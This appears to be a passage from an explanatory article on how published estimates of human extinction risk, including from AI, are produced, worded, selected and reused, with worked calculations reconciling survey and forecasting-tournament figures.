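Among the sceptics, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, put the risk at less than 0.01% in 2024. TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity* contrasts this with the 99.999999% given by Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. LeCun added that an asteroid was more likely to wipe us out. Ord puts the existential risk from asteroids and comets at 1 in a million over a century, so if LeCun meant the comparison literally, his estimate would be below 1 in a million, less than a hundredth of 0.01%.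 The investor Marc Andreessen put the risk at zero.

In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, the data journalist Amanda Shendruk (2026) rejects all such numbers. She calls Hubinger's figure "a hunch with a percent sign", because nobody has measured or calculated anything. She quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who say that forecasters of extinction from AI have no special knowledge or models that make their guesses better than anyone else's. She also thinks talk of extinction distracts from harm that AI does now, such as fraud with faked videos.

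She is right that these figures aren't based on any record of past cases, and that a percentage can make a guess look like a measurement. Her own article changes Hubinger's "within the next decade" to "by 2030", which shows how easily a forecast's terms get changed. But she goes too far in saying that experts' guesses are no better than the public's. On the tournament's short-term questions, experts and superforecasters both did far better than educated members of the public. It is unknown whether that advantage extends to forecasts of extinction.

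Grace makes a more limited case for collecting the guesses. Her survey showed that some people who worked on AI were worried about extinction. People used to say that none of them were, which would have been a strong reason for the public to relax if it had been true.

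## Comparing the numbers: method, wording, selection and reuse

Published estimates of what sounds like the same danger range from less than one in a million to well over 25%. They differ partly because they cover different outcomes and periods. Much of the remaining difference comes from how each estimate was made, how the question was worded, who answered it, and how later writers reused the result.

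### How researchers arrive at a number

Surveys like Grace's are only one method of estimating extinction risk. Beard and colleagues reviewed 67 published claims about 13 kinds of hazard and rated the methods on four points: how well each uses the limited evidence (rigour), how well it handles uncertainty, how easily a small research group can apply it, and how useful the results are. The ratings are informal judgements, and the table describes the field in 2020.

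| Method | Hazards so far | Rigour | Uncertainty | Ease of use | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophical arguments, such as the doomsday argument | Total risk | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Past frequencies and simple models | Eruptions, asteroids, solar storms, pandemics, nuclear war, physics experiments | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Nuclear war, AI | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
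| Bayesian networks | None | Medium to high | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapted large scientific models | Climate, pandemics, asteroids | High | High | Very low | High |
| One person's judgement | Total risk, climate, asteroids, nuclear war | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Opinion surveys | AI, nuclear war, total risk | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Surveys weighted by skill | None | Low to medium | Low | Low | Low |
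| Structured discussion among experts | Pandemics, nuclear war, total risk | Medium to high | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Total risk | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

The method for estimating a risk depends largely on the hazard. Asteroid impacts, eruptions and solar storms have happened often enough for researchers to count them, though the counts can be disputed. One estimate of how often very large eruptions happen is popular with writers on extinction, but volcanologists often consider it too pessimistic. A short record can also make a hazard seem rarer than it is. If an asteroid strike of a certain size has a 0.4% chance of happening each year, there is a 67% chance that a century passes without one. The risk analyst Gordon Woo therefore recommends counting near misses as well as strikes.

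Climate change is well suited to large scientific models, and these already exist. But climate scientists did not design the models for extreme cases, and few extinction researchers have the skills to adapt them. When a model produces a catastrophic result, experts argue over whether it reflects a real danger or a fault in the model.

Nobody can count all-out nuclear wars, but there have been crises and false alarms, and an analyst can combine them in a fault tree. This means starting from the disaster and working backwards through the failures that would have to come first. If several must all happen, their probabilities multiply. As an invented example, suppose a serious false alarm of nuclear attack occurs about once in ten years, and leaders would mistake one in a hundred for the real thing. The chance of war by this route is

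0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, or 0.1% a year

This treats every alarm as equally dangerous. If a tenth of the alarms came during a crisis, when leaders would believe one in ten, the average chance of a mistake would be 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.019, and the risk of war would nearly double, to 0.19% a year. A Bayesian network extends a fault tree to include such links between conditions. As of 2020, nobody had used one to study existential risk directly.

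Even a detailed model of nuclear war may not measure the risk of extinction. *When Communication Enables Catastrophe* uses documented close calls to estimate the risk to a civilisation that keeps its nuclear forces on high alert. It puts that risk at roughly 0.1 to 1% a year, or between 7% and 52% by 2100 if the rate stays constant. But this is the risk that a technological civilisation ends, which some people would probably survive, and the estimate assumes particular military arrangements, such as a readiness to launch on warning.

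There is no record of past AI disasters and no tested model of one. Of the sources that Beard and colleagues reviewed, 45%, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on opinion, without direct reference to data, models or analytical arguments.

Surveys pool such opinions, but the pooled answers may be inconsistent with one another. Suppose three people put the chance of superintelligence at 90%, 50% and 10%, and the chance of extinction if it arrives at 0.1%, 10% and 1%. Multiplying the two medians gives 50% × 1% = 0.5%. Multiplying each person's own two answers gives 0.09%, 5% and 0.1%, and the median of those is 0.1%, a fifth of the first result.

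For new technologies, Beard and colleagues recommend more structured ways of questioning experts. In the Delphi technique, which RAND developed in the 1950s, experts answer in rounds and read an anonymous summary of one another's reasons before revising their answers. Prediction markets, in which people bet on outcomes, are less suitable because no one could collect a winning bet on extinction.

Good questioning can change what experts are willing to consider. For an unpublished 2018 study, David Manheim asked infectious disease specialists about a natural disease that kills a billion people. They disputed that this could ever happen. After he challenged them to give a fundamental reason why not and took them through possible scenarios, all but one accepted that it was possible. The exception thought public health measures would always stop such a pandemic in time. The specialists refused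 to let him quote them because they feared for their reputations. An interviewer who pushes experts away from an estimate of zero may also push their estimates too high.

The 2022 tournament used several of these devices and still changed few minds, so better procedure does not guarantee agreement.

### Baum's reply

Baum replied to the review in the same journal and summarises his argument in the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*. His main point is that most of the studies in the review do not measure the probability of existential catastrophe, because they estimate only how likely an event is and not how likely it is to be severe enough to count as an existential catastrophe.

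Beard and colleagues had already warned readers about this. But Baum's point explains much of the spread, because the same list can include the probability of nuclear war and the probability of extinction from nuclear war, which can differ a hundredfold or more.

Baum also noticed that the methods rated higher for quality are rated lower for ease of use. He adds that a number matters only if it affects a decision. A measure that reduces a risk and has no downside is worth taking whatever the size of the risk. But few measures have no downside, and a government dividing a fixed budget between asteroids and pandemics needs at least a rough idea of which danger is greater.

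Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *Existential Risk Assessment*, accepted the trade-off but thought that researchers could easily do better on both counts. Their review had already described some simple improvements. A few hours of training can teach most people to judge how uncertain they are, and setting out one's assumptions takes little effort. The IPCC uses one set of terms for how likely something is and another for how confident its scientists are in that judgement. Beard and colleagues think people avoid such practices mainly to protect their reputations, since an author who admits to uncertainty can seem less credible.

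### Percentages and odds

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates alongside the 2022 tournament. When asked for percentages, the graduates gave answers close to the experts'. In a follow-up survey, the institute showed people from the same sample ten example probabilities, such as a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning and a 1 in 10 million chance that a newborn becomes US president. It then asked them to answer in the form "1 in X".

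| Median answer for 2100 | As a percentage | As odds | Percentage answer ÷ odds answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction from AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The estimates fell by a factor of almost a million, but the lower figures are not more credible. If Rohlfing is right that there is about a 31% chance of nuclear war by 2100, a total risk of 1 in 15 million would mean that at most one such war in 4.6 million would end the species, even if nothing else could cause extinction. The most likely explanation for the drop is that most of these people had no firm estimate and took their cue from the question.

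The experiment changed both the answer format and the examples beside it, so it can't show which mattered more. In the online discussion of the results, one reader suspected the examples, because most were of very rare events. Another suspected the format, because people usually see odds used for lotteries and percentages for things like elections. Two more surveys could help separate these effects, one with the examples of rare events as percentages and one with odds and only examples of common events.

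There is also a mathematical reason why the scale could matter. Suppose someone feels that the risk could be anything from 1 in a million to 10%, and picks a figure in the middle. On a percentage scale, the middle is about 5%. On a scale of odds, where each step is ten times the last, the middle is

√(0.000001 × 0.1) ≈ 0.00032, or about 1 in 3,200

If a person thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 10% or 1 in a million, the right overall probability is the ordinary average, about 5%. The geometric mean of the two is about 0.03%, roughly 160 times lower. People who think in odds may settle near that lower figure and understate the risk, while thinking in percentages can lead people to overstate it.

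How strongly specialists react to the format is unclear, because the institute tested the odds version only on the public. One of its employees, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a weaker effect among the tournament's participants, because most of the experts had already formed views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A sceptical reader replied that a weaker effect could still be enormous. If odds lowered the superforecasters' answers a thousandfold and the experts' ten-thousandfold, their medians for extinction from AI would be 0.00038% and 0.0003%, both around 1 in 300,000, and the eightfold gap between the groups would almost disappear.

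That is only a thought experiment, but the tournament's participants did have cues, because the organisers gave them earlier experts' estimates as background where these existed. The institute has since named better methods for forecasting low-probability events as a research priority in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, and its employee said that a project on this was under way.

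The answer format matters too. Grace's respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes. For someone who thought an extremely bad outcome had a one in a million chance, typing 0% or 1% would have been much easier than entering 0.0001% and making the other four add up to 99.9999%.

People may also pay too little attention to the size of a disaster. In a survey that the institute ran with the Open Nuclear Network, a non-profit organisation, nuclear experts put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe killing more than 10 million people at 5% by 2045, which is about 17% by 2100 at a steady rate. The tournament's nuclear experts put the chance of one killing a tenth of humanity, around 800 million people, at 8% by 2100. Together, these answers imply that nearly half of all nuclear catastrophes that kill 10 million people would go on to kill 80 times as many, which is hard to believe. However, the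 two panels had different members, which may explain some of the mismatch.

Even the ranking of hazards can depend on the format. In the tournament's public survey, the median estimate was 2% for extinction from AI and 2% for extinction from nuclear weapons. In a 2023 YouGov poll that specified no time frame, 70% of people thought it at least somewhat likely that nuclear war would end the human race, compared with 44% for AI. In another survey that year, by the research group Rethink Priorities, people had to choose the most likely cause of extinction, and 42% chose nuclear war and 4% chose AI.

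### Who answers, and who stays

The people who agree to answer questions about extinction differ from those who don't. In the tournament, 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working on causes related to existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement suggested that the two groups might also differ in personality. Forecasting tournaments are a familiar hobby for superforecasters, but a scientist who spends months debating extinction with strangers is probably unusually open to strange ideas, and may also find arguments about AI more persuasive. The reader proposed giving participants a personality test and recruiting academics from unrelated fields as a comparison. The theory is plausible, but nobody has reported giving the tournament's participants such a test.

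A modest difference in willingness to answer can change a result a great deal. If a share s of a field is worried, and worried people are r times as likely to reply, their share of the replies is

s × r / (s × r + 1 − s)

With s at 20% and r at 4, worried people make up half of the replies. This could happen if 36% of them answered and only 9% of the rest did, for an overall response rate of about 14%. Grace's survey had a similar rate, 15%, so its response rate doesn't rule out a strong bias. Grace's checks on the sample suggest that the bias is smaller than in this example.

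Dropping out has a similar effect. About 19% of the superforecasters left the tournament early. Even if all of them would have given lower figures than everyone who stayed, or all higher, the original group's median would still fall within about the 38th to 62nd percentiles of the remaining answers. Among the experts, 51% left. When more than half of a group leaves, the remaining answers set no limit on the original median, though Karger doubts that it was very different.

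Selection also affects who publishes a number at all. Sceptics of AI risk often refuse to give one, and there seems to be no survey of them comparable to the one of AI safety leaders. When pressed in 2021, Thorstad gave 0.00002%, or 1 in 5 million, for a catastrophe from AI by 2070. That is far below most published estimates, but more than a tenth of the tournament's superforecasters gave a lower figure for extinction from AI by 2100.

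The tournament's medians hide wide disagreement in the raw data. Among superforecasters, the highest estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest, excluding answers of zero. All but two of the 29 AI experts gave answers between about 1 in 1,000 and near certainty. Their answers for 2030 were much further apart, spanning about ten orders of magnitude. The 15 specialists in existential risk agreed most closely on 2100, with most answers within a factor of 100 of one another. They may agree because they know the subject best, or because many belong to the same small community and have read the same arguments.

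The ratio between the groups' medians also depends on the date. For extinction from AI, the AI experts' median was 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, about 37 times for 2050, and 8 times for 2100. A reader who saw only the 2100 figures would underestimate the ratio for earlier dates.

Estimates also depend on which skilled forecasters are asked. Another reader of the institute's announcement pointed out that Metaculus and Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, both give higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The reader admitted that two or three examples prove little, and that people tend to notice examples that support their own view.

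### From estimate to headline

Estimates often lose their conditions as people repeat them. BioEdge's *Eve of Destruction?* reported that people are more likely to die in a mass extinction than in a car crash, based on a Global Challenges Foundation report that gave a 9.5% chance of human extinction in the next 100 years. That figure is almost certainly the Stern Review's 0.1% a year, an assumption in an economic calculation, converted to a century.

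Terms can change meaning in the same way. *Extinction of the human species*, a scholarly review, limits its discussion to existential risks that relate to extinction, then uses "existential risk" and "extinction risk" interchangeably. Someone who quotes a later sentence without that limit could easily apply it to futures in which humans survive.

Official assessments can have the same problem. RAND's 2024 assessment for the US government covered AI, asteroid and comet impacts, sudden and severe climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and very large eruptions. The researchers found that global catastrophic risk had increased in recent years and would probably increase further over the coming decade, though the risk from eruptions and impacts should stay constant. RAND's announcement says that some such risks "raise the specter of human extinction", but its main finding is that risk is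 rising in the much wider category of global catastrophes. That would be true whether the risk doubled from one in a million to two in a million or from 10% to 20%, so the finding cannot support or contradict any percentage for extinction.

The Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health published its findings on 11 October 2026, after about three years of work. It identified 17 threats that could each cause the loss of at least a billion years of healthy life by 2100, according to *Is The World Ending?* (Anderson, 2026). The COVID-19 pandemic caused the loss of about 500 million. Natalia Kanem, the Commission's co-chair, said that two of the threats carried a "non-zero" risk of human extinction this century: nuclear war leading to famine, and the malicious use of AI, including to develop biological weapons. *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* (Dockrill,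 2026) used the phrase "extinction potential" in its headline.

"Non-zero" is a very weak claim, since the risk from asteroids is not zero either. The Commission accepted that asteroids and supervolcanoes could in theory cause extinction, but left them off the list as too unlikely to matter before 2100. So it thought the two named threats were more likely than these, but "non-zero" gives no measure of how likely.

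The Commission's figures for extinction from AI, 0.4% and 3%, are the medians of the superforecasters and AI specialists in the 2022 tournament, the first rounded up from 0.38%. They add no new evidence, though readers of a 2026 medical report might take them for an independent, up-to-date estimate. The Commission labels the threat as people using AI to do harm, but the forecasts covered the wider danger of extinction caused by AI, and much of the tournament's debate was about whether researchers could align AI systems.

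A rough calculation shows how such small probabilities can put a danger on the same list as obesity. If extinction took an average of 40 years of healthy life from everyone alive, the total loss would be about 330 billion years. A 0.4% chance of that is equivalent to losing 1.3 billion years, and a 3% chance to losing almost 10 billion. By Anderson's account, the Commission puts the avoidable loss from obesity at 23 billion. Extinction from AI would only just reach the threshold of a billion on the superforecasters' figure, so even the decision to list it could depend on which group one believes. The calculation ignores people not yet born and any harm AI might do without killing everybody.

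### Two contradictory figures, adjusted

In Grace's 2023 survey, AI researchers gave an average chance of 14.4% that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment within 100 years. The Lancet Commission's lower figure for extinction from AI is 0.4%. The survey figure is 36 times higher, yet a journalist could fairly quote either as expert opinion. The table shows, step by step, how to make the two figures comparable.

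| Adjustment | AI researchers, 2023 | Tournament, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 14.4% | 0.4% |
| Use the median for both | 5% | 0.4% |
| Use the same end date, 2100 | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| Count only extinction | About 1% | 0.4% |
| Compare AI specialists with AI specialists | About 1% | 3% |

The first adjustment changes the researchers' figure the most in percentage points, because a minority of very high answers pulled up the mean. The second assumes a steady risk, so 5% over 100 years becomes 3.9% over the 77 years from 2023 to 2100. If most of the danger comes when advanced AI is new, less of the risk would fall after 2100 and the figure should stay closer to 5%.

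The adjustment for extinction is the weakest. Grace's question did not separate extinction from disempowerment, so the table uses Greenblatt's guess that an AI takeover would have about a 25% chance of leading to literal extinction. Using 10% instead would give 0.4%, the same as the superforecasters' figure, and using 50% would give 1.9%. Greenblatt's guess covers the 300 years after a takeover, so 25% is probably too high for the period up to 2100.

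Switching to the tournament's AI specialists then reverses the original order, in which the survey's figure was much higher than the tournament's. The specialists gave 3%, about three times the adjusted figure for Grace's researchers. One would expect this if the tournament attracted specialists who were already worried, since her survey reached far more people and did not require months of debate about extinction.

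Some estimates still conflict after these adjustments. Hubinger is a specialist, as were the tournament participants who gave a median of 3%, and his estimate of more than 10% is for the same outcome, AI killing all humans. Adjusting for the period widens the gap, because his figure covers ten years and theirs covers 78. At a steady rate, 10% in ten years would mean about 54% by 2100, though he may well expect most of the danger to come when superintelligence first appears. The four years of rapid AI progress between the two estimates explain only part of the gap, because the specialists' median was still only 6% assuming AGI by 2070. Hubinger and the typical specialist in the tournament evidently disagree about AI itself, including how soon it will surpass people and whether anyone will be able to control it.
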